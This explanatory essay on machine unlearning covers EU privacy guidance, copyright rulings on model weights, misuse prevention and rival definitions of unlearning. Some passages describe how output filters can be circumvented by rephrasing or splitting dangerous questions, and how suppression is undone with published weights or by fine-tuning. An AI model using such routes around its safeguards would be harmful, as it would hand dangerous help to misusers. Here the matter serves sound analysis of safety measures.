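France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, takes the view in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (January 5, 2026) that people can exercise their rights over any model that isn't anonymous. This generally includes large language models trained on public sources. The CNIL calls retraining the most effective way to erase data from a model, and allows companies to collect requests and retrain periodically.

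The company must normally respond within one month, which it can extend by two more for complex or numerous requests. If it can't retrain in that time, it can use a filter until the next training run. If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL recommends using filters instead, provided the company shows that they are effective and robust, "i.e. they cannot be circumvented". Taken literally, this condition would exclude every filter researchers have tested. The CNIL probably means something weaker, since it also describes the available solutions as either very expensive and delicate, or imperfect, but it doesn't say how much leakage it would accept.

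Two of its examples suggest when a developer may refuse to remove someone's information from a model. In one, a public figure asks a developer to erase him from a language model that properly informs people about his public functions. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining costs so much. In the other, a model for insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

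Brock's case is somewhere between these. She is a minor public figure, but her address has nothing to do with her novels, and the harm from disclosing it is obvious. Since the CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data against the cost to the company, it would probably accept a good filter for one address and not insist on retraining. It would be less likely to accept a refusal to act.

The CNIL prefers a filter that detects personal data in general over a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. In Brock's case, the system could replace any private person's home address with a placeholder. A blacklist would itself need protection, and its effect on the model's answers could help an attacker work out who is on it. Bogen and colleagues give an older example of a protection that required collecting sensitive data. To stop intimate images from spreading without the subjects' consent,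 Facebook asked people to upload the images to another of its tools so that it could recognise and block them.

The CNIL suggests that when someone makes a request, the developer of a language model trained on scraped text can ask her for the prompts she thinks reveal her data. It also says that a company that can't identify people in its training data doesn't have to keep the data just to make retraining possible. This sensibly discourages hoarding, but a company that discards its data can no longer retrain on the retain set, so a filter may be all it can offer.

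None of this is permanent. The CNIL warns that companies may have to grant requests that they can refuse today if unlearning techniques improve.

As a precedent for suppression, Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to remove links from its European search results without necessarily deleting the underlying information. The comparison only partly supports a developer that filters its model's output, because the developer trained and keeps the weights that encode the information, while a search engine links to pages that others publish.

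Whether suppression is enough also depends on why Brock made the request. It deals with most of her complaint if she objects to strangers finding her house, but does nothing if she objects to the company using her interviews without asking.

### The 2026 draft on web scraping

On July 7, 2026, the EDPB adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* as a draft for public consultation. In *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the law firm Reed Smith reported that the consultation was to run until the end of October and said it did not expect a final version before the end of the year.

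Under the draft, Reed Smith explains, regulators weighing a developer's interests against people's rights should take into account that removing personal data from a trained model is nearly impossible. This difficulty counts against the developer, so a company that argues it can't afford to retrain for Brock may weaken its case for having scraped the newsletter.

The draft also covers sensitive data, such as health information, that a developer collects by accident. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* lists updated or reinforced output filters among the controls that the EDPB expects, and REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* also mentions model unlearning. The EDPB counts unlearning as a safeguard but concedes that it hardly works, and these two positions are in some tension. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible*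 (2026) praises the EDPB for being candid about what current methods can't do, but objects that the draft's requirements don't always account for those limits.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

Copyright law raises the question of whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work, which privacy law mostly avoids. A developer may copy a song when it assembles and trains on its data, the weights may then store the song, and the model may reproduce it for a user. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on whether weights can contain a copy, in rulings issued a week apart in November 2025.

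The High Court in London gave the first ruling on November 4, in a case the picture agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Hogan Lovells notes that it also dropped its claim about outputs. Getty still made a narrower claim, described in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026), that importing and distributing the model in the UK was unlawful because making the weights there would have infringed its copyright. This claim could succeed only if the model was an "infringing copy".

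Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, quotes her finding that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and don't store one. She described them as the product of patterns and features learned in training. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that a model counts as an infringing copy only if it contains an actual copy, and that being able to generate a nearly identical picture is not enough.

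A week later, the Munich Regional Court decided a case over song lyrics that GEMA, a German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court held that both storing the lyrics in the model's parameters and reproducing them in its output infringed copyright. GEMA had used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", and compared the output with the original. According to IRIS Merlin, this comparison was enough to convince the court that the model had memorised the song. In the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and said it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail.

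German law has an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, but commentators describe its reach differently. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, says the court applied it to assembling the training data but not to training the model. According to De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the exception can cover training as long as the model doesn't memorise protected works. If De Bandt is right, a developer that could train a model that doesn't memorise song lyrics might not have to remove them from its dataset.

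The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. GEMA could show that the model produced lyrics, while Getty had dropped its claim about outputs. Still, the courts' reasoning conflicts. The Munich court concluded that the model contained the text because a simple prompt could produce it, whereas under the London court's reasoning, even a nearly identical output would not have shown that the model stored the picture.

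Each court is right about part of the technology. The weights contain no file of the lyrics, but if a short prompt reliably produces the chorus of "Atemlos", they must contain enough information to reconstruct it. Whether the law should call that a copy is a separate question. Critics think the Munich court went too far, and Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that it stretched the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope.

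Neither ruling settles the question. OpenAI announced an appeal, and Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the case could also reach the EU's highest court. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the trial judge in London allowed Getty to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) quotes the court as saying the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software in general. Getty had until February 3, 2026 to file, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, and Hogan Lovells' case tracker listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.

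### What a copyright holder can demand

If the Munich ruling stands, an output filter is not enough, because it would stop the model from reproducing "Atemlos" for users but leave the copy in the weights. A filter would also have made GEMA's case harder to prove, since the evidence came from the model's answers.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and to disclose information, and left damages for later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. Bird & Bird report that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. The firm suggests internal rules, filters, licences and retraining of future versions. Only a licence or retraining would deal with a copy in the current weights, and retraining would work only if other websites in the retain set didn't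 quote the same lyrics.

Whether weight editing would satisfy the Munich court is unclear. An edited model might still contain the chorus even if it doesn't produce it when prompted. Commercial models that reproduced almost nothing from copyrighted books began to reproduce long passages after fine-tuning on other books. GEMA relied on simple prompts, so the court did not have to decide whether text that a model reproduces only after further training is still "fixed" in the model.

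If the London ruling stands, the developer has no copy in the weights to remove, and the remaining dispute is about outputs and training. If Getty wins its appeal, infringement could depend on how the developer distributes its model. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into the UK. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe.

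American law has so far focused more on outputs. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, which authors brought over the training of Llama, the court did not analyse whether the weights were copies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Memorisation mattered only because a model that recites books could harm the market for them, and the court saw little evidence that Llama did this. Bogen and colleagues expect US courts to be more lenient about copies made in the process of producing new outputs than about outputs "substantially similar" to a protected work.

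Output suppression is the natural remedy for copyright infringement, but a program can't apply the legal test. Copying a colour scheme may infringe one work but not another. A filter that catches one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss the next, and it can't tell whether a user wants a parody, which the law may permit. Deleting the picture from the training data is also imprecise, since it may prevent lawful uses.

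A developer might also use a retrained model as evidence. Suppose an artist claims that an image generator copied her drawing. The developer retrains the model without the drawing, gets a similar image and argues that the drawing can't have been the cause. This argument could help in an American court, where independent creation is a defence. Bogen and colleagues call the reasoning "tempting but incorrect", because other copies of the drawing, or works based on it, may remain in the data. If the retrained model produces a different image, that doesn't prove the drawing caused the original resemblance either, because training is partly random.

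### Preventing misuse of hosted and published models

To prevent people from building weapons, a developer needs to keep dangerous help from reaching those who would use it. This doesn't require proving anything about its training data. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can check every request and answer, update its filters when somebody finds a way around them, and close accounts.

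Even an imperfect filter can help prevent misuse. Suppose it stops 99% of dangerous questions and a user needs answers to 20 of them. If each attempt is independent, the user will need about 100 attempts per answer, or 2,000 in total, and the system will refuse about 1,980 of them, which gives the developer plenty of warning. Rephrasing or splitting the questions could reduce the number of refusals, so the developer also has to watch for patterns across requests. The same filter protects Brock less well, because a single answer that gets through reveals her address.

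A developer loses this control once it publishes the weights. Bogen and colleagues point out that open-weight models such as Meta's Llama can't carry system-level safeguards on their own. Anyone who builds a product with one of these models has to add the safeguards, and a person planning an attack has no reason to. The user in the example could download the model and ask his 20 questions without being refused.

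A developer can't recall weights that somebody has already downloaded. For privacy requests, the CNIL recommends that developers supply an updated model and, if necessary, require their customers by contract to use it. This may work with a few business customers, but not with somebody who downloaded a copy in order to misuse it.

Any lasting protection for published weights therefore has to be in the weights. Weight editing has so far not provided it, and exact unlearning requires a forget set, a list of the training data to remove, which nobody can compile for all dangerous knowledge.

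A developer can exclude clearly dangerous material, such as a document that gives the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, or sexual images of children, which are harmful in themselves. Bogen and colleagues say that removing such images may be necessary but is not sufficient. Most dangerous knowledge, however, is latent in harmless material. For example, formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from an ordinary high school chemistry course. They remain derivable as long as the model is trained on the course, but deleting it would make the model much less useful to students.

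Filtering the data before training runs into the same difficulty, which may partly explain why it reduced the measured dangerous ability by only a third in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), quoted by Bogen and colleagues, was more optimistic, suggesting that machine unlearning could help remove abilities that assist with bioweapons or cyberattacks.

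The danger also depends on the user. Somebody who already has a recipe for a toxic substance may need help with only one step, and explaining that step could look like helping with homework. A model that designs drugs is meant to reduce the expertise its users need, and it can't determine on its own whether a molecule is safe for people to take. Changing a model's weights or outputs can't distinguish users who intend harm from those who don't.

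Bogen and colleagues conclude that judges and regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, because perfect results are unattainable. The table uses that standard for suppression. "Insufficient" means a method does not achieve the purpose on its own.

| Purpose | Exact unlearning | Approximate unlearning | Output suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a person's data from a model under Article 17 | Sufficient for the documents the company finds | Undecided | Undecided, though the CNIL accepts robust filters where retraining is disproportionate |
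| Keeping a person's details out of a hosted model's answers | Insufficient | Insufficient | Sufficient if regulators accept reasonable efforts |
| Removing a copy of a work from the weights, if the Munich ruling stands | Sufficient if no other copy remains in the data | Undecided | Insufficient |
| Preventing outputs that infringe copyright | Insufficient | Insufficient | Undecided |
| Preventing misuse of a hosted model | Insufficient | Insufficient | Sufficient if the developer keeps the filters effective |
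| Preventing misuse of published weights | Insufficient | Insufficient with current methods | Insufficient |

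## Which methods each definition includes, and why researchers disagree

A regulator, a songwriter and a developer worried about weapons need different things from a model, and researchers with different needs in mind define "unlearning" differently. Some define it by what a method changes, some by what it aims to achieve and some by what it guarantees. If the company fine-tunes its model with negative preference optimisation (NPO) to make the forty documents about Hanne Brock less probable, these researchers could agree on what the company did and still disagree about whether it was unlearning.

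### What a method alters, aims at or guarantees

The two definitions that Gray and Smith recorded at the roundtable differ over what a method alters. The narrow one includes the NPO edit, which changes the model's weights, but excludes a filter, which doesn't. Anyone with both copies of the model can check for a change by comparing the files. But a change in the weights is little evidence of forgetting, since fine-tuning the model on cookery books would change them too. Gray and Smith therefore also describe the aim of approximating the results of exact unlearning. A method can change the weights without meeting this aim. For example, RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on a dangerous topic, alters the weights but pushes the activations in a random direction that no retrained model would share.

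Bogen and colleagues divide methods by their aim into removal, which keeps chosen data from influencing the weights, and suppression, which keeps chosen content out of the answers. They count retraining, SISA and methods with a proof of closeness as removal. They count most methods for generative models as suppression, including those that change the weights, because the model has already trained on the data and nobody tries to guarantee, even with some probability, that the data left no influence. They write that such methods arguably "have nothing to do with" unlearning and consider them closer to alignment, which is training that steers a model towards the behaviour its developer wants.

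Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, also sort methods by aim, but they classify NPO the opposite way. They list 20 kinds of method, 7 intended to remove knowledge and 13 intended to suppress it. Gradient ascent and NPO are in the removal group because they are meant to reverse the effect of training. RMU and refusal training are in the suppression group, although both change the weights. The two papers differ because Ren and colleagues go by what a method's designers intend it to do to the model, while Bogen and colleagues look at whether the procedure attempts any guarantee. Ren and colleagues recognise that intent is a poor guide to results, and they review evidence that gradient ascent may only suppress what it was meant to remove.

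For Yoon and colleagues, what matters is the guarantee. Under their retraining-equivalence definition, a method has to aim at the model that would result from retraining without a precisely specified forget set, and its developers have to measure how close it came. They sort the other things that papers call unlearning into five groups:

- lowering the probability of chosen outputs, as gradient ascent and NPO do;
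- making the model unreliable on chosen inputs, as RMU does;
- overwriting facts, which includes the Harry Potter experiment;
- training the model to refuse;
- controlling the system while it runs, with filters, prompts or decoding rules.

They consider all of this useful work that needs other names.

Their list is stricter than their definition, because the definition allows a weight edit that tests show to be close to a retrained model. A competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, which Liu describes, judged edits this way. The organisers gave contestants a small image model trained on photographs of faces and asked for an algorithm to produce 512 edited copies. They then compared these with 512 models they had secretly retrained without the forget set. Retrained models scored about 0.19 on the competition's measure, the winning method about 0.12 and simple gradient ascent about 0.06.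 So methods without any proof can be judged by the retraining standard, and some come much closer to it than others. However, a good score is evidence about only one model and one forget set, while the formal definition has to hold for all models and forget sets.

### Three other schemes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines machine unlearning, in a glossary entry drawn from a 2025 report, as selectively removing "the influences of specific training data points" from a trained model. This is closest to the narrow definition, because a filter removes no influence from the model. The NIST definition states an aim but gives no test of whether a method has achieved it. One of NIST's own examples, removing "unwanted capabilities or knowledge" from a foundation model, fits the definition awkwardly because often nobody can tell which data points a capability came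 from.

Liu's 2024 overview is broader. He groups the research into five forms:

1. exact unlearning;
2. differential privacy, which limits the influence of every example;
3. fine-tuning a model to forget known examples;
4. fine-tuning it to forget a concept or fact whose examples nobody can list;
5. asking the model, in the prompt, to behave as if it had forgotten.

Liu starts from the idea of matching a retrained model, and the later forms on his list are progressively further from it. He seems aware of this, since he puts a question mark after the fifth form. He also puts "unlearning" in quotation marks for the second form, where the company may not need to do anything after training.

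Shankar and colleagues instead sort unlearning by its result, into three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model no longer gives the content in reply to ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the content is weaker inside the model, but somebody might still recover part of it. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the forget set. A developer can't tell which level an edit has reached from the method used, because only attacks on the edited model show this.

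The levels differ in which attackers they resist. Behavioural suppression works against someone who sends ordinary prompts, attenuation makes an attack harder for someone who knows how the model was built and edited, and true forgetting is supposed to hold even against someone who has the weights.

The scale works well for planted backdoors because nothing else in the training data supports them. It works less well for Brock, because a retrained model may still give her address if another document contains it. The top level of the scale treats equivalence to a retrained model and protection against attackers as one property, although they are separate.

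### Ten methods under three definitions

In the table, whether a method meets the narrow definition depends on what it alters. For the retraining-equivalence definition, "with evidence" means that the developers compared the edited model with a retrained one and found them similar.

| Method | Narrow | Broad | Retraining-equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SISA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
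| Certified removal | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the stated bound |
| Gradient ascent and NPO | Yes | Yes | Only with evidence |
| Replacement training | Yes | Yes | Only with evidence |
| RMU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusal training | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Corrected next-token probabilities | No | Yes | Disputed |
| System prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Output filter | No | Yes | No |

All three definitions include the methods in the top three rows, which developers can seldom use on a large language model. The narrow and broad definitions differ near the bottom of the table. The retraining-equivalence definition differs from the narrow one over the weight edits in the middle rows, which include most of the methods designed for language models. A researcher who switches from the narrow definition to the retraining-equivalence one can therefore no longer call much of the field's work unlearning.

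Replacement training and NPO need evidence for different reasons. Replacement training in the Harry Potter experiment was meant to match a retrained model, as the strictest definition requires, but the experiment had no such model for comparison. NPO isn't designed to match a retrained model, but researchers have tested it against one on TOFU.

### Refusal training and detachable add-ons

If one company trains its model to reply "I don't know where Hanne Brock lives" and another adds a filter that gives the same reply, a user can't tell the two apart. Gray and Smith's wording is inconsistent about whether the trained refusal counts as suppression. The narrow definition excludes methods that suppress outputs "without adjusting the underlying model", and refusal training does adjust the model, so this wording doesn't exclude it. But they also describe suppression as working by "aligning the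 underlying model or adding system guardrails", which would include refusal training because it is a form of alignment.

Researchers who classify methods by their aims or guarantees don't have this difficulty. Bogen and colleagues and Ren and colleagues would both call trained refusal suppression, and Yoon and colleagues call it "policy-oriented alignment". These researchers have the better case, because teaching a model a new reply gives no reason to expect that it has lost the old one. The change to the weights does matter if the company publishes its model, because every copy then keeps the trained refusal until somebody trains it away, whereas the filter stays on the company's server.

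An add-on makes the line harder to draw. Developers often fine-tune a model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the system computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows high, the two hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many.

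Ren and colleagues hold that an edit stored separately from the original weights "cannot truly erase" anything, whatever loss function the developer used, because those weights are still there. Xu and colleagues, in contrast, count changes to "knowledge-bearing adapters" as parametric unlearning, though they add that changing the weights doesn't by itself show that unlearning succeeded.

Ren and colleagues are right about a company that keeps $W$ and $BA$ in separate files, since deleting the second file restores the original model exactly. Some systems activate the add-on only when a detector flags a question as similar to the unwanted material, which makes it work much like an input filter. But the company could also add the two tables together, save $W'$ and destroy $W$. The result would be an ordinary edited model, no easier to reverse than one edited directly to the same values. Whether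 the edit is an add-on therefore depends on how the company stores it.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a customer's emails and stores everything the model learns from them in an add-on. When the customer asks for deletion, the developer deletes the add-on. This is exact unlearning, because the remaining base model was never trained on the emails. If an add-on was instead trained to hide the data, deleting it undoes the removal.

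### Models that stay the same

A company can imitate a retrained model without changing its own model's weights. If Merchant and Levy's correction to next-token probabilities worked perfectly for Brock, the system would give each answer with the same probability as a retrained model.

Ren and colleagues would count a correction to next-token probabilities as unlearning. They define the task as finding an output distribution as close as possible to the retrained model's, and they state that methods need not adjust the weights. Yoon and colleagues also compare with the retrained model, but they exclude the correction because the "underlying weights are unchanged". Their measure of closeness could still admit it, because they allow developers to compare behaviour after combining the model with a set of prompts and a decoding rule, and the correction is a decoding rule. The exclusion therefore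 depends only on their requirement that unlearning return an updated model.

However, unchanged weights can't be the real objection, because a model trained with differential privacy can satisfy the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition for one deletion without being changed. Read literally, the narrow definition would exclude this model because its weights haven't changed, but include an NPO edit that has no guarantee.

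A better reason to treat the two unchanged models differently is that only differential privacy extends the match to the weights. They are almost as likely as they would be after retraining, so somebody who steals them learns little about the deleted example. The decoding correction makes only the outputs match, so somebody who steals the weights can run the model without the correction and ask for Brock's address. "The outputs match a retrained model's, but the weights don't" fully describes this second case, and Yoon and colleagues would have no reason to object to that description.

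### Data that the weights never held

A company might remove the forty documents before it trains any model. The resulting model would come from the same distribution as the retrained reference, so it would meet Shankar and colleagues' standard for true forgetting. But it would not have forgotten anything, because it never learned from those documents. NIST's definition excludes this kind of filtering because it requires removing influences from a trained model. Bogen and colleagues come closer to including it, since they say removal methods typically act on the data before training.

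This company doesn't need to claim unlearning, because it can tell Brock that it never trained on the documents, which is simpler and at least as strong. But the case does show that the retraining-equivalence definition describes only the final model, while the word "unlearning" also implies something about how the model was produced.

Many chatbots also search a collection of documents for each question and put what they find into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the parish newsletter is in the collection, the chatbot can give Brock's address even if the weights contain no trace of it. Deleting the newsletter from the collection stops this.

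Liu presents such a system as an alternative to unlearning. The developer keeps any material that people may want back, such as newspaper articles, out of training and in the database, and satisfies a request by deleting the entry. Liu cites an experiment by Min and others in which this approach nearly matched ordinary training. Retrieval can't replace training altogether, because some of what a model learns, such as a preference for concise writing, isn't in documents it could look up. In an earlier passage about copyright, however, Liu describes exact unlearning as "extending to retrieval-based systems". He can include them because deleting an entry gives a clean, provable guarantee.

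Xu and colleagues avoid the question by using separate terms. They call deleting a source record "data deletion" and deleting an item from an index, a cache or a chatbot's memory "state deletion". Neither shows that the information has stopped affecting the system. The company may have deleted the newsletter but kept a program's summary of it, or a stored answer about where Brock lives. They reserve "system-level unlearning" for changing every required part of the system, including such copies, and then checking that the information doesn't return after later updates.

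In what Ren and colleagues call "RAG-based unlearning", the developer adds the forget set to a searchable database. When a question matches an entry, the system adds an instruction to keep the matter confidential. Adding Brock's address to a database can therefore be called unlearning, while Liu treats deleting it from one as an alternative to unlearning.

### Arguments for reserving the word

Yoon and colleagues mainly argue that the word "unlearning" implies more than many methods achieve. A reader can't tell from it whether a method aims to match retraining or only to change the answers to certain prompts. Shankar and colleagues' survey shows how easily this confusion arises. It gives the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ bound as the formal meaning of approximate unlearning, then lists gradient-based methods and model editing under it. But gradient ascent has no such bound, and the survey soon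 afterwards classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression. A reader who stopped at the first passage would believe that the company's edit for Brock came with a mathematical guarantee.

A natural reply is that giving "unlearning" a stricter meaning wouldn't prevent such mistakes, because the confusion here is over "approximate". Liu uses that term for everything short of exact unlearning and notes that others use it only for definitions in the style of differential privacy. Bogen and colleagues call methods with proofs "inexact unlearning".

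Another argument, from Yoon and colleagues, is that a forget set gives an objective target, while a request to forget a fact or topic requires policy choices that the training data can't settle. For example, a request to forget how to make bombs doesn't specify whether the model may still explain the relevant chemistry. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it's unclear whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Forgetting Stephen King could mean forgetting his life, his novels, quotations from them or the films.

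This is only partly convincing, because somebody has to choose the forget set too. Deciding whether Brock's should include reviews of her novels is much like deciding whether forgetting King includes the films. Yoon and colleagues also accept that the distance from a retrained model can reasonably be measured in several ways. Once the company has fixed the list, the measure and the tolerance, success no longer depends on anyone's judgment, but the same is true of a fully specified policy such as "never output 9 Mill Lane". Unlearning in their sense differs from any rule about outputs because it concerns causes, specifically what the model would have been like without certain data.

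Their third argument is that some benchmarks count a failure to answer as forgetting. Researchers who rely on these benchmarks get better at blocking answers and report this as progress in unlearning. The problem is real, but using the word "unlearning" more strictly might not fix it, since several papers have dropped even TOFU's comparison with a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues concede that the word concerns them less than the mismatch between what papers imply and what they test.

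### Arguments for a broad word

The broad definition is more common today. Even Bogen and colleagues, who are among its sharpest critics, acknowledge that "machine unlearning" now commonly includes suppression. The strict definition is older. Cauwenberghs and Poggio, and later Cao and Yang, used "unlearning" for procedures meant to match retraining. Defenders of the broad definition can reply that language changes.

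People also have good practical reasons to want the other methods, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. Preventing unsafe replies, withholding facts about a person and correcting errors all reduce harm, and developers can often do them without access to the training data. In many deployments the main risk is that users will see something they shouldn't, and a system that reliably doesn't answer addresses that risk. Yoon and colleagues deny only that these methods are unlearning. They argue that not answering is enough unless an application needs the data's influence to be gone or the result to survive later changes to the model.

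Liu separates two motives for unlearning, which help explain why the sides argue about different things. Some people want to revoke access to their data, and they may need proof that it has been removed. Others want to correct a model that learned something false or dangerous, and they can accept one that is "sufficiently safe", much as developers accept an image classifier that is sometimes wrong. Brock could have either motive.

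His most interesting argument for a broad definition is that prompting is "perhaps not fundamentally different" from fine-tuning. Neither comes with a proof of unlearning. He suggests comparing them by how well each steers the model and how hard each is for an attacker to undo, and in 2024 he guessed that fine-tuning did better on both. If an unproven edit to the weights counts as unlearning, it is hard to see why an equally effective unproven prompt would not.

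Bogen and colleagues would accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion, that neither should be called unlearning. Liu's argument doesn't rule this out. He adds that people don't really unlearn things either, since someone who claims to have unlearned something has usually learned it well and decided to stop using it. That is a fair description of people, but anyone with the weights of a model that was told to pretend not to know something can run it without that instruction, which nobody can do with a copy of a person's memory.

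A compromise would keep "unlearning" as the general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this reasonable if authors reserve "data unlearning" for claims about a retrained reference and test those claims against one. The remaining disagreement would then be mostly about the word "unlearning". The qualifiers would work well for RMU, whose developers want to change what a model can do across a whole subject. They would work less well for the company's NPO edit, which looks like data unlearning because it has a forget set of forty documents. Without comparing the edited model to a retrained one, the company can't show that the edit is more than a change in behaviour.

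### What the agreement amounts to

Writers on all sides agree with the roundtable that people should distinguish methods by what each one does, though they didn't all reach this view independently. Cooper and Liu both attended the roundtable and co-wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

The agreement is about disclosure. It doesn't specify what a description must contain, or require anyone to remove anything. A company could truthfully tell Brock that it had "applied NPO to the model weights", and she would know the approach but not whether strangers can still get her address. The proposals for labelling methods go further, and each fills a different gap.

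Ren and colleagues ask whether a method is meant to remove or to suppress. This distinction helps a developer choose among methods, but it only describes what a method is intended to do. Yoon and colleagues want authors to name the reference model, explain where it came from and report how far the altered model is from it. They would also compare the two models' general abilities. Shankar and colleagues want any claim of unlearning tied to the kind of attacker it has been tested against.

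Xu and colleagues' scheme is the most complete. It covers, in order, what somebody has requested, which parts of the system the request applies to, where in those parts the information could be, what the developer changed and what the tests establish. They apply it to ToolDelete, a method that trains a model to stop using a particular software tool. The tests support a claim that the model has become worse at using the tool. They don't support a claim about the whole system, because they don't check what earlier uses left in files or outside services.

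They add rules that would prevent some evasions. The developer has to set the thresholds for success before looking at the results, and can't drop a part of the system from the claim because that part failed. A missing test leaves a claim unsupported. If a business partner holds a copy of the database that the company can't inspect, the company has to say so and can't announce that the system has forgotten Brock.

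The test has to fit the purpose as well. Gray and Smith explain that a method meant to stop word-for-word copying should face a test for copying, while one meant to protect privacy should face a test for facts, however the model phrases them. One expert at the roundtable added that such tests never give a plain yes or no. Suppose the company asks for Brock's address with 500 questions chosen at random from those that users might ask, and the model never gives it. With 95% confidence, the true rate of leaks is below about 0.6%, because at that rate a run of 500 questions without a leak would happen only one time in twenty:

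$$(1 - 0.006)^{500} \approx 0.05$$

The figure also applies only to questions of that kind, and not to those of an attacker who is searching for a weakness.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose the company announces that "the model has unlearned the author". The sentence doesn't identify what about Brock the model was supposed to forget, what the company changed, what it compared the result with or how it checked. Here is a version that does, with invented figures:

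> We listed forty documents that mention Hanne Brock and tried to remove their influence on the model, in particular its knowledge of her home address. We fine-tuned the model's weights with NPO to make the documents less probable, and used interviews with other novelists to preserve its other abilities. We did not retrain the model from scratch. For comparison, we trained a much smaller model without the documents, but a model that small might not have memorised the address even if it had been trained on them. When asked 500 questions in varied wording, the edited model gave the address 4 times and the comparison model never did. After brief fine-tuning on other people's addresses, the edited model gave it 210 times and the comparison model still never did. We have not tested compressed copies of the model. The documents remain in the database that our chatbot searches.

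The first sentence gives the target, and the next two give the change. The comparison model is the reference, and the company admits its weakness. The rest gives the evidence and its limits.

Fine-tuning on other people's addresses couldn't have taught the model Brock's, so the 210 answers are strong evidence that the edited weights still contain it. The last sentence of the longer version is worse for her, because it means the chatbot can look the address up. Both facts are compatible with the announcement that "the model has unlearned the author" if "unlearned" is used broadly.

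The same announcement could have described very different methods. After exact unlearning, the company could write, "We retrained the model from scratch without forty listed documents. Other documents may still contain the address." With a filter, it could write, "The weights are unchanged. A filter blocks answers that contain a private person's home address, and in our tests it missed 4 of 500." In the first case, Brock can ask the company to search for more documents, and in the second, she can ask whether it plans to publish its weights.
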